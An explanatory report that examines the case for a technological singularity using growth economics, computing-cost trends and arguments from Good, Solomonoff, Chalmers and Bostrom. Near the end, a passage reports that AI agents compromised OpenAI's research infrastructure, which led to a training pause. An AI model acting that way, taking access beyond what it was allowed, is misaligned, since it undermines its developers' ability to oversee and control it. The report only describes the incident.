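# Could Computing Progress Produce a Technological Singularity? The Argument and the Objections from Economic Growth Models

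## What a singularity is, and the growth theory needed to judge it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological progress, or the growth of the economy that depends on it, speeds up without bound. The idea usually starts from computers. Computation has become steadily cheaper for decades, and some computer scientists expect this trend to lead to machines that can do research, including research on better machines, which would make progress self-reinforcing. Over the past decade or so, several growth economists, who study why incomes rise over the long run, have put the idea into their models and found conditions under which it holds and others under which it fails. People use the word "singularity" for at least four different things, so these meanings need to be separated first.

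### Four meanings of one word

The oldest meaning does not depend on computers. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his friend the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The remark is a single sentence in a long piece. It specifies no date or quantity, and does not make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". A growth model cannot test this meaning directly, because human affairs could change past recognition while every economic statistic stayed finite.

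The British mathematician Good (1965) described a narrower idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at all intellectual activities, and used "intelligence explosion" for what would follow once such machines designed still better ones. The term refers to a rapid rise in AI capability, which might or might not bring a similar rise in economic output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it more strictly, for AI capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. The paper uses a separate term, "self-sustaining acceleration", for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers, computing hardware or other outside inputs. This report uses "intelligence explosion" in the looser sense of a rapid acceleration of AI progress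 caused by AI systems improving AI.

A third meaning comes from mathematics, where a quantity that undergoes a "finite-time blow-up" passes every finite value before a definite date. The fourth is a practical definition that can be checked against data. The Yale economist Nordhaus (2017; final version 2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined the singularity as the time when economic growth crosses 20% a year. At that rate output doubles in under four years, compared with 35 years at 2%. Growth of around 20% or 30% a year is called explosive growth, whether or not anything ever becomes infinite. Nordhaus's 20% threshold is arbitrary but measurable. An economy that jumped to 20% and stayed there permanently would meet his definition, even though its growth had stopped accelerating.

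The term has more meanings than these. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine, including a point past which nobody can predict the future, and noted that even the 1993 essay in which the writer Vernor Vinge coined the term mixes several. Sandberg thought the confusion was harmful because many readers assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and they dismiss the subject because nothing physical becomes infinite.

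### Growth that stays finite and growth that does not

Growth economists' standard distinction between two types of growth explosion comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is the blow-up described earlier. Forecasters who name a year for the singularity do not always mean the same type. Aghion and colleagues read Vinge as predicting Type II, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045, as predicting Type I.

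One of their examples shows how the finite kind can arise. Suppose machines perform every task in producing goods, so that output equals the level of technology times the stock of machines. Each unit of capital initially yields 0.3 units of output a year, people invest a fifth of output in new machines, and 5% of the machines wear out annually. The stock of machines then grows by 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.05, or 1% a year. If technology also improves by 1% a year, output grows at 2%, which looks ordinary. But better technology makes every machine more productive, which raises output and therefore investment in new machines. After 69 years, technology has doubled and output grows at 8% a year. After 139 years, technology has quadrupled and output grows at 20%. The growth rate keeps rising forever but is finite in every year.

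A blow-up needs stronger feedback, in which the growth rate depends on the very thing that is growing. Start output at 1 and its growth rate, g, at 2%, and let the growth rate rise with the square root of output. When output quadruples, growth doubles. Since the square root of output grows half as fast as output does, g itself grows at the rate g/2. A little calculus turns this into a simple rule: the number 1/g starts at 50 and falls by one half every year. It reaches 5 in year 90, when growth is 20%, and zero in year 100, when growth is infinite. Written out, the growth rate in year t is

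g(t) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.01t),

and output is 1/(1 − 0.01t)². The table sets this path beside ordinary exponential growth, which keeps the same 2% throughout (both with continuous compounding).

| Year | Growth rate with feedback | Output with feedback | Output at a steady 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2.7% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 75 | 8% | 16 | 4.5 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 6.0 |
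| 99 | 200% | 10,000 | 7.2 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 7.4 |

A quantity can reach infinity in a hundred years if each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes about 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15, so infinitely many fit into a century. Aghion and colleagues give the general case. If the rate of change of technology A equals A raised to the power 1 + φ, then A reaches infinity whenever φ is above zero, at time 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting level. The example above has φ = ½, with the rate of change multiplied by 0.02. If φ is exactly zero, growth is exponential, and if φ is below zero, the growth rate falls over time.

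Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives an example in which A changes at the rate A × log A, so its growth rate rises forever, but A is finite at every date. Even much faster growth stays finite if improvement comes in separate rounds that each take some minimum time and add a finite amount, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date.

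Hardly anyone expects a literal infinity, so a blow-up date is best read as the date by which the model must have broken down. World population is the classic case. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model in which more people produce more inventions, and better technology then feeds more people. This makes the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which roughly fits the very long historical record and implies a blow-up. The historical trend pointed to 2026. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011), a post on the blog Singularity Hypothesis, observed that falling fertility was already pulling growth below that trend well before then. The year 2026 arrived without a blow-up.

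Some growth theorists reject any equation that implies infinite knowledge, because infinite knowledge is impossible. Sandberg objects that a model can fit well for a long time and still fail later, which seems right. Ordinary exponential growth must also fail eventually, because the volume of space anyone can reach, even at the speed of light, grows only with the cube of time. But this reply creates a problem for believers in a singularity: if the model must fail before year 100, how high growth gets depends on when it fails. Growth peaks at 10% if the feedback in the table stops in year 80, and at 4% if it stops in year 50. An equation that reaches infinity at a finite date therefore does not by itself show that an economy would ever pass Nordhaus's 20%.

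### Production, productivity and the capital share

To say whether such feedback is likely, economists start from a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The most common one is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, and α is a number between zero and one. Doubling both inputs doubles output. The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity, or TFP: output per unit of all measured inputs combined. Nobody observes it directly. Statisticians work it out as what is left over. Say that capital grows by 3% in a year and labour by 1%, and that α is one third. The inputs then account for growth of 1% plus 0.67%. If output in fact grew by 2.67%, the missing 1% is TFP growth, and most economists read it as technological progress, though it also catches errors of measurement and everything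 else that the inputs leave out.

The exponent α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, meaning the percentage change in output that a 1% change in capital causes. If α is one third, 10% more capital yields a little over 3% more output. In a competitive economy, α also equals the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. Economists can therefore measure α using national accounts, which record incomes. The capital share has usually been around a third.

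The capital share, α, matters for growth because the economy produces its own capital. Higher productivity raises output, part of the extra output becomes new machines, and those machines raise output again. In the standard model, with a constant share of output invested, TFP growth of g eventually raises output per worker at a rate of g/(1 − α). If TFP grows at 1.33% and the capital share is one third, output per worker grows at 2%. With a capital share of two thirds, the same TFP growth would yield 4%. At a share of one the formula no longer applies, because labour plays no part in production and the economy is the machine-only one described earlier, in which the growth rate never stops rising.

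In this formula, automation speeds up growth, because α rises as machines take over more tasks, and growth rises with α. But Aghion and colleagues point out that automation has been under way since the Industrial Revolution, while growth rates and the capital share were both fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Something in the simple formula must therefore be wrong.

### Substitution and diminishing returns

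One candidate is how the formula treats the replacement of one input by another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms make this replacement, as the percentage by which they shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The production function above fixes σ at one. A more general version, the "constant elasticity of substitution" function, allows other values, which lead to very different results.

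A hypothetical economy has two equally important inputs, information capital (computers, software and related equipment) and everything else. Both inputs and output start at 1. Information capital then grows a hundredfold, or a millionfold, while the other input stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the information capital | Output with a million times | Information capital's share of income at 100 times |
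|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 | 91% |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | just under 2 | 1% |

When σ is 2, the plentiful input dominates and output grows roughly in proportion to it. When σ is 0.5, output can at most double, however many computers are added, and nearly all income goes to the input that stayed scarce. Aghion and colleagues call a function with σ below one a "weak link" production function, because the slowest-growing essential input limits output. Nordhaus builds his model of the singularity on the same parameter. All three rows of the table assume that computing power grows a millionfold, but their economic outcomes differ widely, so being sure of that growth settles very little about the economy.

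Diminishing returns also appear in two places, the first of which is ordinary production. If the workforce and technology stay fixed and α is one third, eight times as much capital only doubles output, because each extra machine has fewer people to run it. Saving and investing alone therefore cannot keep incomes growing for ever, and long-run growth has to come from new ideas.

Ideas may also have diminishing returns. If they get harder to find as technology advances, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Economists write the strength of this effect as β. When β is one, each doubling of the technology level halves the growth that a given research staff can deliver, so the staff has to double to keep growth steady. The worked example that blew up assumed the reverse, that being richer made further growth faster. Cunningham and colleagues state the condition for accelerating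 growth as an elasticity, the percentage by which the flow of new technology rises when the existing stock rises by 1% and outside inputs stay fixed. Below one, growth dies away; at exactly one it is exponential, and above one it accelerates by itself. They report that in industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity from ideas building on earlier ideas is well below one. AI researchers would add a second loop, in which better technology also means more and better researchers, and whether that could lift the total above one is a separate question.

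### The record: 2% a year for 150 years

Any theory of a coming acceleration also has to fit past growth, which has been surprisingly steady in the United States. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) stresses that US income per person has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. The Depression and the Second World War appear as a dip and a rebound around that trend. At 2% a year, income grows nearly twentyfold over 150 years.

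Electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived over the same years. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, quotes Jones as saying that apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate. Several had automated parts of research through better instruments and tools, so research has been partly automated before, and this has not so far caused growth to accelerate.

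The same line also has a more pessimistic reading. Perhaps growth would have slowed without electricity and then computers, which only kept it at 2%. In slides for a talk on his essay, Jones (2026) raises the possibility that AI will likewise be the latest great idea to keep growth at the old rate a while longer. His earlier work lends this reading some support. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) found that part of US growth since the 1950s came from rising education and a rising share of investment going into ideas, neither of which can rise forever. On this reading, the steady 2% is partly luck, because temporary boosts arrived about as fast as ideas got harder to find.

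Either way, the worked example does not fit the record of the last century and a half. If the growth rate had risen with the square root of income, a twentyfold increase in income would have raised it from 2% to nearly 9%, but it is still about 2%. Anyone who expects a singularity from computing therefore has to identify something that would make the feedback stronger than it has been. The usual candidate is a machine that can replace human researchers. Jones emphasizes how steady growth has been, but he thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence would raise the growth rate.

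## The argument from cheaper computation to a singularity

The argument that computing will lead to a singularity has four premises: computation keeps getting cheaper, enough computation yields machines with human-level intelligence, those machines design better machines, and the resulting acceleration spreads to the whole economy. Good argued in 1965 that intelligent machines would build better ones. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, reasoned from falling computing costs to human-level machines, and Vinge relied on the same trend in 1993. Kurzweil combined these ideas in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and extended them to economic growth. The evidence is strongest for falling computing costs and weakest for economy-wide acceleration.

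### Computation keeps getting cheaper

Nordhaus calculated that the cost of a standard computation, after inflation, fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. Taken literally, that rate would cut the cost by 24 powers of ten over the 74 years and double computation per dollar every 11 months, but the whole vertical scale of his own chart covers only 16 powers of ten. He probably meant either a continuously compounded rate or a 53% yearly gain in the computation that a dollar buys, which would mean computation per dollar doubled every 1.3 or 1.6 years, respectively. Even at the slower pace, a dollar bought more than ten trillion times as much computation in 2014 as in 1940.

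Progress since then has been similar. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Three years of data that include one such jump are weak evidence for a long-term projection.

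These figures also use the peak speeds on chips' specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach, partly because chips sit idle when memory can't supply data fast enough. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, traced Nvidia's datacentre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Calculating speed doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years at the levels of precision that matter most for AI, but the size and speed of the attached memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At these rates, calculating speed grows roughly a hundredfold in a decade, while memory size and speed grow about eightfold. Release prices also doubled about every five years, which implies that peak speed per dollar doubled every two to two and a half years, somewhat slower than Epoch's estimate for the recent period.

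Many buyers paid more for computation in 2026. An ageing chip normally gets cheaper to rent, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100, a design from 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it has a commercial interest in reports of a shortage. By November, rents had risen nearly 60% in a year, according to *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報). New hardware is getting more expensive too. Stanciuc's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) reported that a memory shortage will raise the price of many servers with Nvidia's AI chips by over 15% from early 2027. The shortage of computation may be easing, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested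 by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Engineers are still improving chips about as fast as before, but the price of computation also depends on demand, and useful AI raises demand.

The amount of computing hardware in use, or compute, has grown much faster than its price has fallen, because companies are spending more on it. Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If each dollar also buys 49% more compute each year, the company's compute grows about sixfold annually. Most of that growth comes from the increase in spending, which no company can sustain at this rate for very long.

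The larger question is whether a long trend will continue. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 used the doubling of coal extraction as a guide to technological progress in general. He later predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil's answer to this kind of failed forecast is that each technology levels off but a successor takes over, so the overall trend stays exponential. This has been true of computing so far, with mechanical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits each continuing the trend. But it is a generalization from the past and does not explain why a successor must always arrive on time.

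### Enough computation yields human-level intelligence

Moravec (1998) wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power". He estimated how much power they would need by starting with the retina, because he understood what it does. The retina detects edges and motion, and a robot-vision program that does the same work needs about a billion (10^9) operations a second. He then scaled this figure up to the whole brain. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his estimates changed. The table compares them with the figure Nordhaus used and gives the cost of enough H100 chips to reach each speed. The chip's price and performance come from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, which puts an H100 at about 10^15 operations a second for $40,000.

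| Estimate of the brain's capacity | Method | Operations a second | Cost in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Counting switching operations | 10^12 | $40 |
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 | $400 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | $4,000 |
| Nordhaus, 2017 | Range of existing estimates | 10^18 | $40 million |

The estimates differ by a factor of a million, but hardware has now passed all of them. Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. In 1988 he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10^13 operations a second by 2020 or 2030, and an H100 does a hundred times that for four times the price. In 1998 he expected a $1,000 machine to reach 10^14 operations a second by about 2030. By Epoch's figures, that speed cost around $1,100 on the average AI chip at the end of 2025. These comparisons overstate the chips' general performance,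 because they reach these speeds only on the simple, low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

In 2022 the American supercomputer Frontier passed 10^18 operations a second. Scientists used it to run simulations, but its speed alone did not make it intelligent. A computer only carries out its program, and Moravec's method estimates how much computing power a brain-like program needs but does not provide a way to find one. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought in the 1970s that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

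Researchers have since found a general way to use computation to search for the program. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until the model does well on its data. This suggests a different comparison with the brain, based on learning. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that performs 10^14 to 10^18 operations a second performs 10^23 to 10^27 by the age of thirty. SemiAnalysis reports that AI companies now rent clusters of 24,000 chips or more in a single deal. At an H100's peak speed, 24,000 chips would take between 70 minutes and 16 months to perform as many operations. This range is so wide that the brain comparison is of little use for predicting dates.

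Developers have scaled up training quickly. The amount of data used to train notable AI systems grew 2.7-fold a year from 2010 to 2025, compared with 1.3-fold a year over the previous six decades, according to Our World in Data. The compute that large models require has been doubling every six to ten months. People pay for the work that the resulting systems do. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis saw companies running groups of AI agents on long, multi-step tasks, and projected that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, would account for over a fifth of all daily code submissions by the end of the year. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives examples from 2026 of AI helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them.

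Algorithms and data improved at the same time, so it is harder to say how much of this progress more compute caused. *The Price of Progress* (2025) partly tests the effect of the computation a model uses to answer questions. Across 138 models, the yearly gain in benchmark performance was about two fifths smaller when the study held the price of running the models constant, so a good part of the gain accompanied higher spending on each answer. Holding the price constant made no difference among the seven leading models, but that sample is too small to settle much. Price is also only a rough measure of computation, since it includes the seller's profit.

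Moravec and McCarthy were therefore both partly right. Large amounts of compute were necessary, and so were new methods that could use them. Vinge (1993), in *The coming technological Singularity*, relied more heavily on the hardware trend when he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. No machine had surpassed people in general capability by 2023, but in 2026 his date looks much closer to correct than it did for most of those thirty years.

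### Intelligent machines design better machines

By definition, Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses everyone at intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of these activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first step is hard to dispute given the definition, but the conclusion does not follow from it. An explosion requires rapid improvement, and the first step shows only that machines could improve, not how quickly.

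An example with invented numbers illustrates the gap. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 on some scale and spends a year designing a successor with an ability of 150. In every row of the table, each machine designs a better one, as Good said it would.

| How improvement continues | Ability after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new machine a year, each gain half the last | 150 | 197 | 199.9 |
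| One new machine a year, each gain 50 points | 150 | 350 | 600 |
| One new machine a year, each 50% better than the last | 150 | 759 | 5,767 |
| Each gain 50 points, each design taking half as long as the last | 150 | Infinite (from year 2) | Infinite |

If each gain is half the last, ability never reaches 200, no matter how many machines follow. That would happen if research problems got harder faster than the machines got better at solving them. Constant gains of 50 points produce steady progress if each design takes a year, but if the design time keeps halving, ability grows without limit in a finite time, which is called a blow-up. A blow-up requires the time for each round of this loop, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the "generation time", to shrink towards zero. That is hard to achieve if each round includes training a large model, and harder still if it includes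 making new chips.

The table also depends on ability having a natural scale, which nobody has found. Many recent models avoid this problem by measuring efficiency, or how much research a machine can do with a given amount of computation. If efficiency doubles, the same hardware does the work of twice as many researchers. The same paper points out that these models describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers grows but their quality stays about the same, whereas Good had in mind machines that get smarter. It treats the models as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could work on intelligence as well as efficiency and would presumably choose the best mix.

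Vinge added a reason to expect that somebody would start the process. He argued that superhuman machines would offer such great advantages that competitors would do whatever it took to build them first. The rush to automate AI research fits his argument well. But competition affects how hard people try, and Good's conclusion also depends on that effort continuing to produce results.

### Faster AI spreads to the whole economy

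According to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, Kurzweil argues in *The Singularity Is Near* that incomes grow because workers become more productive, that they become more productive mainly because technology improves, and that an AI that can do AI research will make technology improve ever faster. This argument conflates two meanings of "technology", the performance of computers and whatever raises output in hospitals, farms and building sites. Nordhaus objects that "the economy does not run on bits alone". People need food and houses, and producing them takes labour, energy and materials as well as information.

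An economy's growth rate is the average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by each sector's share of spending. Suppose computing receives 5% of spending and grows by 50% a year, while everything else grows by 1.5%. The whole economy then grows by 3.9%. If computing becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls to 1%, total growth drops to 2%, even though computing still grows by 50% a year. If lower prices instead lead people to buy so much more computing that its share rises to 50%, the same growth in computing raises total growth to almost 26%.

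Nordhaus compared prices and spending for 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012, and found that the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This shift lowered the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information services gained share as their prices fell, but Nordhaus found no consistent sign across the six sectors involved that falling prices were the cause. In his model, unbounded growth requires that businesses be able to replace their other inputs with computers, so consumers' choices alone could not produce it.

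Kurzweil seldom gave figures for economic growth, but in a January 2001 essay he wrote that the American economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year, which he described as the speed limit that policymakers had set. FAI checked the years from 2002 to 2024 and found growth above 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil also expected recessions to be "shallow and short lived", but the one that came about seven years later was the deepest since the Great Depression. His 3.5% claim was about what the economy could do, so slower growth does not strictly refute it. But he also wrote in the essay that long-term growth would continue at a "double exponential rate", and no such growth occurred, even though computing kept improving much as he had predicted.

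In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil accepted that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s but blamed the measurements. As a student he used an IBM computer that cost MIT $3.1 million in 1963, or about $30 million in 2023 money. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful, yet it adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. He has a point, since a phone does many things that no one could buy in 1963. But valuing its computing power at the 1963 price would make a single phone worth trillions of dollars, which no buyer would pay. At that price, people bought computation only for their most valuable problems. They now use most of it for things worth little more than its low price. FAI similarly suggests that each further tenfold gain in computing power is worth less to people than the one before.

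Kurzweil's better argument is that GDP leaves out most of the value of free services. Americans spent about two hours a day on social media in 2019, and he valued that time at the minimum wage to estimate a benefit of over $1 trillion a year. This is probably too high, because people would have enjoyed some of those hours without social media. Even the full amount was only about 5% of American GDP at the time. Social media took roughly fifteen years to reach that size, so including it would raise annual growth by about a third of a percentage point, which is far too little to turn 2% growth into explosive growth.

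Machines that can do everything could still have a much larger effect. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and leading economist, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do "in our time", but he expected productivity to keep rising without any great acceleration. Nordhaus thinks Simon was wrong to combine the two, because machines that could do all human work would probably make productivity accelerate sharply. Steam and electricity made workers more productive but still needed workers. Nordhaus illustrates the difference with aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots.

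## Stages of machine intelligence

Several writers have described stages between a machine that helps researchers and one that replaces them. Reaching one stage is a reason to expect the next only if it supplies something the next one needs. How soon the next stage follows depends on how long that contribution takes to have an effect.

### Solomonoff's milestones and the infinity point

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the American AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed an early scheme of one past milestone and six future ones, with dates and equations.

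| Milestone | What marks it | When Solomonoff expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The 1956 Dartmouth meeting that began modern AI research | Past |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, most likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps only 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | Perhaps only 5 to 10 years after B |
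| E | Problem-solving ability near a human's, in several fields | A few years after C and D |
| F | Capacity near that of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | Capacity many times that of the community | About 11 years after F |

Solomonoff based the steps up to E on his judgement of the field. He considered B the worst bottleneck, partly because commercial work was drawing graduate students away from general theory. The order of his milestones was evidently not fixed, since language models have reached D without B, unless their general training method counts as such a theory. He was right that a machine would have to learn English from examples, because nobody could program in every nuance by hand.

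From E onwards, he gives a mechanism. Training the first human-level machine is expensive, but copying its memory into a second machine costs little, so money buys researchers. These researchers make computers cheaper, and the same money then buys more of them. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on the machines, as a fraction of what machines equal to the whole human community would cost at the starting price. Then

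dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c.

The first equation adds machine researchers in proportion to spending and to what a dollar buys. The second makes computing improve in proportion to the number of researchers, and Solomonoff chose 0.173 so that a community of constant size would double computing power per dollar every four years. Combining the two gives

dc/dt = R + 0.087 × (c² − 1).

The community's growth therefore rises with the square of its size, and for any positive R its size becomes infinite on a definite date, which he called the "infinity point". He guessed that hardware equal to ten thousand human brains would cost $100 million by about 2025. If people then spent $10 million a year, R would be 0.1 and the infinity point would come 11 years later, in about 2036. Spending a hundred times as much, which would raise R from 0.01 to 1, shortens the wait only from about 21 years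 to four and a half.

Solomonoff knew that an infinity usually means the equations are no longer valid, but he still thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years. This looks too confident given the pace his equations require. With R at 0.1, the community doubles in a little over five years, reaches ten times its original size just before year ten, and reaches a hundred times about a year after that. Computing power per dollar now doubles roughly every two years, but it would have to double every five months when the community is ten times its original size, and every two weeks when it is a hundred times. Somebody has to design and manufacture each cheaper computer before it can add any researchers, so growth would probably slow well before the community grew a hundredfold. The second equation also assumes that twice as many researchers make progress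 twice as fast, no matter how advanced the technology already is.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that recent economic models of automated research apply Solomonoff's feedback loop mostly to software, which can improve without new factories.

The ten years between E and F have probably shrunk to almost nothing. Solomonoff allowed ten years because ten thousand machines would have been expensive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers on its current hardware, if each expert-level AI researcher needed about as much computing power as today's systems do. These companies now employ thousands of human researchers. A developer that reached E in AI research could therefore reach F almost at once.

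### From human level to superintelligence

Many discussions reduce the path to two steps, parity with the human brain and then superintelligence. The best-known version is in *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. In his account, the rate of progress equals the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. People supply nearly all of the effort at first. Once the system supplies most of it, effort rises with the system's ability, and the second step could take days, though Bostrom also considers months and decades. But if the difficulty rises as fast as the effort, progress doesn't speed up.

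Parity with humans is a poor marker for the start of the second step, because machines have reached it at different times in different respects. Hardware passed the usual estimates of the brain's speed years ago. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes machines passing the popular version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. People had talked about this milestone for decades, but daily life went on much as before once machines reached it, and conversing like a person did not by itself enable a machine to build a better one.

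The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the path three stages. "AI" in his sense is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
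3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers deliberately chose long periods. He thought the later steps might well take only years, but he would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

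He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to imitate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on whether people reach AI by a method that can be extended. Human reproduction can't easily be extended, because it creates human-level intelligence but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain neuron by neuron might have the same limit. Machine learning can be extended, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The second premise has held up well, because today's AI systems came from machine learning.

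The third premise is Good's argument with its hidden assumption made explicit. The assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He imagines a machine that needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. If this pattern continues, intelligence reaches a hundred times its original level after 49 generations. That would take 98 years if the machines never got faster, but it takes less than four because each one works twice as fast as the last. If each percentage gain is instead half the previous one, intelligence never rises more than 22% above its original level, however fast the machines work.

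Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability seem to have large effects. He notes that Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But this example compares people working on one problem at one time. It doesn't show whether the next problem would have been harder, which matters because the argument depends on gains continuing over many generations.

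He divides defeaters into situational ones, such as a war or an energy shortage, and motivational ones, in which people or machines choose not to continue or someone prevents them. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. When he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, however, the consensus was that the American government would not stop such research, for fear that a foreign power would succeed first.

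Both motives were visible in 2026. On the same weekend that OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for about two weeks. In August it restricted work on a model called Astra, whose share of the computing hardware used for this kind of training fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved other models onto the free chips, which offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model can therefore leave total research computing almost unchanged.

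### Ranking machines against people

In 2023, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a finer scale in *Levels of AGI*, which ranks systems by comparison with skilled adults. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of the mental work that people do.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better |
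| 2: Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3: Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human |

The 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" uses the same levels for narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and for general systems, which earn a level by reaching it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. It places the chess program Stockfish at level 5 among narrow systems and ChatGPT at level 1 among general ones.

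The scale is useful for describing a system, but it doesn't explain how a system would move from one level to the next. Its percentiles also rank performance without showing how large the gaps between levels are. If the best people are only slightly better at a task than average ones, a single improved model could go from level 2 to level 5, but if they are far better, the same progress could take years. Level 5 also has no upper limit, so it includes both a machine that barely beats the best human and one that is a million times better.

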